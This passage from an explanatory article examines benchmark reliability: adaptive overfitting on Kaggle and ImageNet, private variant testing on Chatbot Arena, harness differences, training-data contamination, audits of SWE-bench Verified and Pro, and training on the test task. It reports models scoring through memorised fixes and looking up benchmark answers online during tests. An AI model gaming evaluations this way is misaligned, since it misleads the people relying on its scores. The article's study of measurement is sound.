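The five competitions with the largest average gaps had unusual data. One was the competition with the faulty split. Another had a public test set of 90 items, and a third had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The last two had private test sets of 209 and 100 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

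The Kaggle results give little assurance about smaller benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 items, a twentieth of the recommended minimum. Roelofs and colleagues also chose not to study changes in rank. Even without overfitting, a competition can name the wrong winner, because contestants' scores are often so close that chance errors of a fraction of a point can move them many places.

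### Why was the damage so small?

The simplest explanation is that developers could improve their systems more easily than they could overfit. Roelofs and colleagues draw this conclusion from the Kaggle data. Suppose chance moves a score by half a point and a better training method adds three. A developer who keeps whatever raises the score will keep the better method, along with a few useless changes that raised it by chance, but most of the gain will be real. The coin-toss contestant had no real improvements to find, so any gain came from chance.

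Publication habits may also have helped. Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard algorithm called the Ladder, which reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin and otherwise repeats the previous best. This hides the small differences that the coin-toss contestant needs. Researchers do something similar without meaning to, because they tend to publish only when they have clearly beaten the previous record. This habit limits what one group learns from another, but it does less to limit a single group that can run the test on its own computers as often as it likes. Groups could do this with ImageNet because most researchers developed their models on a portion with public labels.

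Another possibility is that the models were too similar to overfit in very different ways. A test misleads when one model outscores another by luck. If the models were all trained in much the same way and make many of the same mistakes, luck causes smaller differences between their scores. Recht and colleagues saw many shared errors among CIFAR-10 networks but found little evidence for preferring this explanation to the Ladder.

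Feldman and colleagues argue that a test is harder to exploit through repeated submissions when each question has more possible answers. On a yes/no test with 50,000 items, a random answer sheet gets about 25,000 right and typically differs from that by about 112. With 1,000 categories, as on ImageNet, it gets about 50 right and typically differs from that by only 7, which gives an attacker much less to exploit. They prove that, for moderate numbers of submissions, producing the same error in measured accuracy takes at least *m* times as many submissions with *m* categories as on a yes/no test, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

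They also tried to overfit ImageNet on purpose, starting with a model that was already about 75% accurate. The most effective strategy was to guess only between the model's two top-ranked labels for each picture, instead of among all 1,000. After 5,000 submissions, this attack had raised the score by about 3 points. Since a deliberate attack gained so little, a researcher who is just trying out ideas will probably gain less.

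The number of categories can't be the whole explanation, though. Forty of the Kaggle competitions used a score called AUC, which people normally apply to choices between two categories, and in most of those the public and private scores also agreed well. The explanations are compatible, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." He emphasizes rankings instead of scores, because an error that all the competitors share cancels out when they are compared.

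His group tested this with a dataset called ImageNot, which they describe in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. It has as many pictures and categories as ImageNet but is otherwise as different as they could make it. A program chose the pictures from the web by how well their captions matched a category, and nobody checked the labels by hand. Popular network designs still ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and the size of each improvement over earlier designs carried over too.

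This is strong evidence that ImageNet rankings were meaningful, but it comes from a field where competitors used the same training pictures and could all test as often as they wanted. The argument that errors cancel depends on this equality, because the error is no longer shared when one competitor gets many more attempts than the others.

### Twenty-seven attempts before Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, became the most influential leaderboard for chatbots. It has no fixed questions. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Arena converts the votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model *i* has a skill βᵢ and

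P(i beats j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

This lets the Arena rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them. Fresh prompts also prevent developers from fitting a system to a fixed set of old questions by trial and error. But every rating still includes some luck, because it depends on which prompts the model happened to get and who voted on its answers. If a company submits many versions and publishes only the best rating, that rating will partly reflect good luck.

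In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies could do this. They compiled records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled live comparisons from January to March 2025 to look for unreleased models. In the months before Meta released Llama 4, its family of language models, they counted 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard. Google had 10 private models during the same months. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

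The Arena did not require companies to publish the ratings of these variants. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories, and inferred that only some providers knew they could test models privately. Most of the authors work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and has its own models on the Arena, as they acknowledge.

How much could 27 attempts be worth? Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and their ratings differ only by luck that follows a bell curve. Any one of them has a 2.3% chance of landing more than two standard deviations above its true level. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

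1 − 0.977²⁷ ≈ 0.46

or nearly one in two. On average, the best of the 27 sits 2.0 standard deviations above their common level.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues can be used to express this in Arena points. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, without telling the organisers. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The reported margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation due to luck was about 11 points. A 17-point gap between identical models would then be unremarkable, and the best of 27 identical models would gain about 22 points from luck alone.

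A 22-point lead on the Arena's scale, which resembles that of chess ratings, means winning only about 53% of the votes between two models. A lead that small can still easily decide a ranking. If a competitor's model is really 15 points better but is submitted only once, the company with 27 identical variants would be expected to finish 7 points ahead.

Real variants differ, so choosing the best of them raises a score more than choosing the best of several identical copies. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. The gap is about twice what chance alone would typically produce, so part of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

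The paper's estimates for larger numbers of variants come from simulation, and they conflict. One summary puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. More attempts should produce a larger gain, so either at least one figure is wrong or the two rest on different assumptions. Testing more variants certainly raises the score, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

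Private testing has a reasonable defence. A company with several candidates has to choose one, and choosing the one that people prefer may give the public a better product. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck has a standard deviation of 11 points, as before. The winner's rating would be about 46 points above the average variant's, of which 35 would be real and 11 would be luck. If the Arena then rated the released model on new votes alone, the advantage from luck would disappear. Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for testing models before release, but they object to the secrecy, the unequal access and the freedom to hide bad results.

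Even the real 35 points measure only what Arena voters prefer. A variant might win because it solves more problems, or because its answers are longer and friendlier. The listed version may also differ from the one customers get. Singh and colleagues note that the Arena did not guarantee a match, and they cite press coverage of Llama 4 Maverick on this point.

Companies with more models in the Arena also received more of its data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of the comparisons, while the highest figure for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. The organisers had committed to a consistent rate across models in a policy published in December 2024. They had also removed 205 models from circulation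 but officially listed only 47 as removed.

When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. This suggests that developers could gain from training on Arena data, but it doesn't show that any company on the leaderboard did so.

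The Arena differed from the classical studies in three ways. Its ratings depended on a few thousand votes instead of 10,000 or more fixed items, the leading models had similar ratings, and some competitors had far more attempts than others. Rankings are less reliable under these conditions, but this doesn't contradict the ImageNet results.

### Two correct scores on the same day

A company can also run one model under several conditions and publicise the best result. A recent case involves ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in its "provider adapter" harness.

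The standard harness runs models from all companies the same way. The adapter adds features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the text available to a model while it works. A long puzzle produces a long record of moves and results, and software has to select which parts to keep in the context. If a rule that the model worked out earlier is no longer there, the model may have to work it out again, or may fail.

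Both numbers can be correct because they describe different systems. The first is for Astra in a general-purpose harness, and the second is for Astra with software made for it. The 37-point gap is much too large to be luck. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to use for choosing between models under equal conditions. The second figure is more relevant to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own software, provided the customer's work resembles the puzzles.

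The gap between the 99.9% score and a rival's score from the standard harness would reflect differences between the harnesses as well as between the models. In a fair comparison, the rival would use an adapter from its own maker, or neither model would use one.

Such mixing is common in the tables that companies publish with new models. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined four announcements from one week in September and found that companies had run new tests on their own models but often copied their competitors' scores from leaderboards or from one another. He accepts reusing a score when the conditions are the same, but objects that the new model may get the latest harness and a careful search for good settings while its competitors appear with older or less favourable results.

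Differences in test conditions can change a score by more than the gap between models. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own model Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's table gave the same two models 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 is ahead in both tables, but a reader who took its score from Anthropic's table and Sol's from Meta's would conclude that Sol was almost 20 points better.

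## How do test questions get into training data?

A language model can learn a benchmark's answers directly from its training data, much faster than developers can learn them from repeated test scores. Researchers use the term *contamination* when a model's training data contains test questions or answers, either word for word or reworded.

### How the answers spread

Some benchmarks, like SWE-bench and the AIME, use material that was already on the web. The AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and websites post its problems after each contest. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched web text for exact copies of test items and found some from both benchmarks. Across all the benchmarks it checked, most of the copies it found included the answer as well as the question.

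Exact copies can also get in when developers assemble data for the later stages of training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the language model Olmo 3, which its developers publish in full. One reinforcement learning dataset contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find it only because the data was public, and most companies keep their training data secret.

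People also make new quizzes and datasets out of old benchmarks. *Infini-gram mini* traced copies of GSM8K, OpenAI's collection of school arithmetic problems, to such material. A developer could remove every file named GSM8K and still train on its questions under another name.

Public discussion spreads test questions and answers too. Some items from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached the web because blogs and papers quoted them as examples. An answer can also appear online without its question. One SWE-bench item comes from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, and its tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1, which the model had apparently learned from Django's release notes.

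Reworded copies are the hardest to recognise. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a copy if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its later training data, and found such copies for every item in MBPP, a benchmark of beginner Python exercises, and for at least 76% of the items in CodeForces, a harder programming benchmark. These figures do not mean that anyone leaked the test. One MBPP item, for example, asks for a function that flattens a list containing other lists, a standard exercise that very likely appears on the web in other versions.

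Reworded copies of test questions can still raise scores a lot. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. When such copies made up 4 in every 10,000 training examples, a rate the researchers consider realistic, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points in three models.

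They found no copies of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched, so the experiment shows what contamination could do, not that it affected Olmo's published score. Training on MuSR did not improve results on a related benchmark of detective stories, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that benchmark anyway.

A model with internet access can look up answers during a test, even if it never saw them in training. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* cites an experiment in which some models' performance on question-answering benchmarks fell by 15% when researchers blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosted some of the test data. Writing new questions after a model's training has ended doesn't prevent this if the answers are online. Epoch AI's harness for SWE-bench Verified prevents it by blocking network access.

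### What can the checks find?

The most common check looks for overlapping text. Before training, a developer deletes any document that shares a long enough run of words or characters with a test item. This catches exact copies but very few reworded ones. Spiesberger and colleagues tested several companies' published filters on the reworded copies they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5%. All the methods together removed about 11% of the CodeForces copies and less than 1% of the MBPP copies. Only someone with access to the training data can run this check.

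Some benchmark authors add a long random string, known as a canary, to their files. Developers can then delete every document that contains the canary, and outsiders can test whether a model can reproduce it. The method depends on developers filtering for the canary, and it misses any copy without one, such as a question quoted in a blog post.

People who can't see a model's training data can check it for test questions by asking the model to recite them. An exact recitation of something long and unusual is strong evidence that the model saw it, but many tests rely on much weaker evidence. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) hid parts of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and asked six models to fill them in. It flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised on average. One model, DeepSeek-R1, partly matched the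 hidden text 76.6% of the time but made no exact matches in a stricter version of the test. A partial match is weak evidence of memorisation because someone who knows a subject can often guess roughly what is in a missing answer option.

A related method checks whether a model assigns unusually high probabilities to the words of a test, but *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) points out that most commercial models don't provide these probabilities. A model can also learn from a text without being able to repeat it, so these methods can miss test questions that were in its training data. When they do detect memorized questions, they don't show how much memorization raised the model's score.

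Comparing scores on old and newly written items comes closer to answering that question. *MathArena* (2025) compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems and found that many models did better on the older ones than their 2025 results would suggest, often by 10 to 20 points. However, new items may be harder or easier than the old ones, as Recht and colleagues found with ImageNet. Similar items may also already be online. *MathArena* found such matches for eight of the 2025 problems, though these were mostly easy problems that didn't affect the overall results.

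### GSM1k

The best-known comparison of this kind used GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) worked at Scale AI, a company that sells data to AI developers. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they had people write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K and called the new set GSM1k. One problem is to find the price at which Lee must sell six shares, bought at $40 each, to make $24.

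The researchers tried to make the new problems as hard as those in GSM8K by matching the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In a 15-minute test, another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

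Later models differed much more. Some scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The scores of the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dropped little or not at all. Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

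Zhang and colleagues then checked whether memorisation explained the gaps. Models that assigned the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but only loosely (rank correlation 0.36). One model had one of the largest gaps without assigning the text an especially high probability. It had been trained on machine-written data designed to teach step-by-step solutions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this data taught the model the reasoning behind GSM8K answers without including the problems themselves. The Llemma models, by contrast, had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but almost no gap.

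The leading models had no gap, perhaps because their developers filtered the data better or because the models had learned arithmetic so well that memorised answers added nothing. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) tested the effect of model size by comparing models trained with and without leaked GSM8K items. It measured how much more the leak helped on GSM8K than on a modified version of the same problems. This extra advantage increased with model size in models without reinforcement learning, but decreased with size after reinforcement learning.

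Researchers have continued to find gaps, mostly in small models. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports drops of 2 to 7 points on GSM1k for the SDAR-Chat model family. With more than 1,200 problems in each test, two scores near 85% can differ by almost 3 points by chance, so the smallest drops may not be meaningful. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the numbers in GSM8K problems and counted reasoning errors. The error rate rose by 6 points for the small model Gemma 2 2B and by about 1 point for GPT-4o, but fell for two other small models.

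*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether four small models had memorised benchmark items by adding other examples from the same benchmark to the prompt. Extra examples normally make a model more confident about an item's text, so a loss of confidence suggests that it had memorised the text. Confidence fell on 21% to 78% of GSM8K items, depending on the model, and on none of the items in a version with redefined arithmetic operators. The paper concludes that GSM8K had partly leaked into the training data. That is plausible, but examples may also help more when the operators are unfamiliar, which would produce the same contrast without memorisation.

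The original gaps could still have other explanations. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that they would also appear if GSM1k were harder than GSM8K in some way that nobody had controlled for, or if models had adapted to the style of GSM8K problems.

GSM1k can no longer serve as a fresh test because its problems are now on Hugging Face, in Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset. Zhang and colleagues had promised to publish them by June 2025 at the latest, because they expected school arithmetic to be too easy by then to tell new models apart. A new model that scores as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K may have trained on both.

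### SWE-bench Verified as the standard test

Jimenez and colleagues checked for leakage when they released SWE-bench in October 2023. They gave several models the files that needed changing and compared results on fixes from before and after the start of 2023. Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older items and 4.23% of the newer ones, and most other models also showed little difference. The researchers found this largely promising, but with scores this low, an effect of memorisation would have been hard to see.

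In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 items from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI selected them after having 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original items, with three developers reviewing each one. AI companies then made the Verified score a standard part of new model announcements.

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 items and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some items didn't run reliably on their machines. If a system solved 75% of the 477 items and would have failed all the missing ones, its score on the full 500 would be 71.5%. The actual effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that leaving out its own 16 unreliable items changes GPT-5 Mini's score by about 0.1 points.

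By mid-2025 the best models had passed 70% on SWE-bench Verified, and researchers began to ask how much of the benchmark they remembered. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of Verified items. On issues from other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas, the best result was 53%, which shows how well a model can do from general familiarity with well-known software. The 23-point difference could come from having seen the benchmark's items, or from knowing its 12 projects unusually well.

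### The audit of February 2026

Progress then slowed, with the best Verified score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two investigations, one of the grading and one of contamination.

To check the grading, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in about 82 of the problems (59.4%).

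In about 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task was to get a tool that draws diagrams of code to read type annotations, which are notes about what kind of data a program uses. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the issue, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In about 26 others, the tests checked for features that weren't in the issue. For one of these, the tests covered three separate faults in a mathematical function, but the issue described only one. The remaining seven had other problems.

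If the flawed problems were impossible and all the others were sound, the highest score a system could earn without knowing the answers would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

Scores earned fairly should therefore level off near 84%. A much higher score would mean that a system had passed tests it could not pass fairly. The record score of 80.9% was still below this limit, so it does not by itself prove contamination.

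OpenAI chose these problems because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. Few of the 362 problems OpenAI didn't choose can be impossible, because o3 solved them consistently, although some may have tests that incorrect fixes can pass. The true limit could also be somewhat higher than 84%, since a model that follows a project's naming conventions might guess a required name.

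To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every Verified item: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per item and could change its approach between them. Every model reproduced parts of the original fix or the problem text for at least some items. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a fix when given only the item's identifier. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that its questions hadn't revealed them. The published results don't give the number of items each model could recall.

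OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work, so it stopped reporting them and advised others to do the same. OpenAI competes with the companies whose scores it was questioning, which is a reason for caution. But it published examples that anyone can compare with the public tests, and it says it first noticed the problem in its own models. Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

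Anthropic kept reporting a score, but its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe looking for problems that showed signs of memorisation and leaving them out of the headline figure (*SWE Atlas*, 2026). This removes some of the advantage of memorisation, but companies' scores are no longer comparable if they exclude different problems.

### How much of the Verified score was familiarity?

Researchers can measure the effect of familiarity by disguising the code. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near each fault. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The software still worked the same way and had the same faults.

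| Model and test | Original code | Disguised code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 Verified items with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer issues | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 |

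Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, while rewording the issues made almost no difference. Models also had to search much more. In one Django example, a model needed 37 actions to repair the original code and 217 to repair the disguised version, though it produced the same patch for both.

New names can make code harder to follow even for a programmer who has never seen it, so the drop might have nothing to do with memory. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.4-mini 110 issues more recent than the model, taken from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps collecting new issues. The new names didn't lower its score on these, and the number of actions it took rose by only 8%, compared with 76% on Verified. This supports the explanation that models rely on familiar code. But the model solved only 19 of the 110 issues, so the same proportional drop as on Verified would have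 been only four or five issues, which random variation could mask.

The 6 to 14 points reflect familiarity with the original code, which includes useful knowledge as well as memorised fixes. A programmer who has used Django for years would also work faster on that code, and customers who use Django benefit from a model that knows it.

Leakage is unlikely to explain most of the rise since 2023. Most of the fixes were already public when Anthropic trained Claude 2, yet it resolved only 1.96% of the original items when it wasn't told which files to change. Later systems had stronger models, and their harnesses let them search, edit and run code. Verified also excludes many unfair items, so scores on it are higher than on the full benchmark. In the disguise experiment, models kept 75% to 92% of their original scores.

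The last six months of the rise are much harder to interpret. The increase from 74.9% to 80.9% amounts to 30 problems, and the effect of familiarity is at least that large. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems, equal to 6.2 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Some earlier models may have solved them too, in which case these problems contributed little to the increase. Comparing older and newer models on the 82 flawed problems would help. If most of the newly solved problems were among those 82, recall or guessing would be the likely cause. Gains on the sound problems would be better evidence of ability, although memorised fixes can help with those too.

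### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Scale AI tried to make the benchmark harder and less exposed to leakage. In Verified, 161 of the 500 problems need a change of only one or two lines. Every Pro problem needs at least ten, and the average fix changes 107 lines in four files. People also wrote out the details that the tests would check, because otherwise many correct solutions would fail. Without these details, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

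SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 problems in three groups. The 731 public problems come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons, but nothing technical stops them. Another 858 problems from similar projects are private, and the last 276 come from code that Scale AI bought from start-ups.

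In February, OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. The best models' scores on the public problems then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI.

Part of that rise may come from a change in test conditions. The starting figure matches a score that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, in a run limited to 50 steps and $2 per problem. GPT-5 scored 25.9% at high effort in that run and 41.8% in the same paper's main results. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% in the limited run and 42.7% in the main results. Measured from 41.8%, the rise to 80.3% would be 38.5 points instead of 57.

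In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that marked 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each of these under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The engineers judged 249 problems broken (34.1% of the 731), compared with 200 (27.4%) in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

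A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for a benchmark with that many broken problems. Some broken problems are too easy, because their tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The rest have tests that are too strict or descriptions that are incomplete or misleading, all of which should make a good system fail. Assuming that every other problem is sound, OpenAI's percentages give these approximate figures:

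| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken problems | 200 | 249 |
| Of these, mainly too easy to pass | 30 | 69 |
| Of these, unfairly hard | 170 | 180 |
| Score from solving everything except the unfairly hard problems | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Unfairly hard problems that a system scoring 80.3% must have passed | 26 | 36 |

Even a perfect programmer would be expected to score around 76%, so the top system must have passed at least 26 to 36 problems it should have failed. It may have passed more, since it probably failed some of the sound ones. It could have inferred the hidden requirements from nearby code, learned what such tests usually expect from practice tasks in the SWE-bench format, or memorized the original fixes. The published totals are consistent with any mixture of these. The reviewers may also have judged some problems unfair when they weren't.

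Deng and colleagues reported a best score of 17.8% on the problems from private code, lower than on the public ones. They attribute this to the difficulty of company software, but leaked public fixes would also produce a gap in that direction, so the comparison can't show whether fixes leaked.

Deng and colleagues set aside 858 private problems from similar projects to check for overfitting, and these would make a better comparison. If a system that scores 80% on the public problems did nearly as well on the private ones, leaked fixes could explain little of its score. A large drop would suggest leakage, but broken tests could also cause a drop, so someone would first have to check the private problems for the same faults.

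## Is it fair to train for the kind of task on the test?

A system trained on thousands of repair tasks in the SWE-bench format will probably do better on SWE-bench Pro, even if it has never seen a Pro problem. Such training isn't contamination, but a system without it might be just as good at software engineering and still score lower.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of the kind of task on a test when training a model, without using the test's own questions. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but object to comparing models that have had different amounts of it.

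### Practice, data selection and leakage

A developer that wants a better score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, could add thousands of multiple-choice questions from other exams to its pretraining data, so that the model learns to read four options and answer with a letter. Several developers have openly done something like this. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 put instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers, into pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering.

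The developer could instead train several small models on different mixtures of text, test each one on MMLU, and train its full-size model on the mixture that scores highest. Nobody has added MMLU questions on purpose, but the chosen mixture may well contain more text that resembles them. Google and Meta used experiments like this to choose the data for Gemma and Llama 3.

Training on MMLU's own questions would be contamination. With the other two methods, the questions are new to the model, so the score still shows that the model can answer new questions of this type.

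Developers have set different limits on training data that resembles a test. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports that the makers of Flan, a large fine-tuning collection, removed 44 tasks because they were related to MMLU. The makers of Tulu 3 excluded a training dataset only if it overlapped with more than 2% of their test suite. Flan's rule excludes some practice for the test, while Tulu 3's targets copies of test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) also screens for copies, checking 1,535 practice tasks for exact matches and close paraphrases of 3,251 test items, including those of Terminal-Bench.

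### Are newer models better for the same compute?

To find out how much this practice matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining but no later stage. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. All had publicly available weights and a known amount of training text, which allows an estimate of the computation used in pretraining:

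compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), so its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Llama 2 70B is almost nine times as large but was trained on only 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. For this study, the two models count as nearly equal in training compute.

The researchers split the models at November 2023, because technical reports from around then start to mention practices that could amount to training on the test task. They then fitted this equation to the scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark:

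A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute. A model with too little compute scores at the level of random guessing, r. Once log C passes a threshold c, accuracy rises by α for each further unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. Subtracting an older model's score from that of a newer model with the same compute leaves only θ and noise, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute.

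That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Newer models seemed to make much better use of the same computation.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues next fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions for each benchmark. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 problems from two public collections of mathematics exercises. Older models often improved a great deal, some of them from the level of guessing, while newer models gained comparatively little. On both benchmarks, the remaining difference between old and new models was small and not statistically significant. On MMLU, the newer models were half a point behind. They were half a point ahead when the researchers favoured them by searching for their best fine-tuning settings.

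A result that isn't significant doesn't rule out a real difference. In a second version of the analysis, the estimated leads are close to zero, with standard errors of 0.9 points for MMLU and 3.2 points for GSM8K. The 95% margins are therefore about 2 points either way on MMLU and 6 on GSM8K. Both margins are well below the original leads, but newer models could still be several points better at the school arithmetic in GSM8K.

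Equal practice also changed the ranking. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. Before practice, the Qwen 1.5 family looked far better than the older Pythia family, whose models all scored near chance. Afterwards, scores in both families rose with compute along about the same trend.

### Recreating the gap

The equal scores might have some other cause, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to reproduce the gap using only older models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the practice data. These copies outscored the unmodified originals by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones, as one would expect if only some of the newer models had been trained on such data, since all the copies had. When the researchers then gave the copies and the originals the same further training on practice data, the lead disappeared.

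They also trained a program to guess whether a model was old or new from its compute and GSM8K score. The program was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. After the older models had been trained on this kind of task, it was right only 52.5% of the time.

Another check separates the format of a question from its content. Take the question "Which gas do plants absorb from the air?" In the *cloze* format, the harness calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the text, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the answers under the letters A to D and the model has to respond with a letter. A model may rank carbon dioxide first in the cloze format but still give the wrong letter in the multiple-choice format. Small models, for instance, strongly tend to choose A.

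ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use the cloze format, and newer models had no significant lead on either. When the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, newer models pulled ahead by about as much as on MMLU. Giving all the models equal practice removed that lead too. When the researchers put MMLU's questions in the cloze format, the newer models' lead mostly disappeared.

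Memorised answers probably don't explain this pattern, since the questions were the same in both formats. The newer models had mainly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, with little sign that they knew more.

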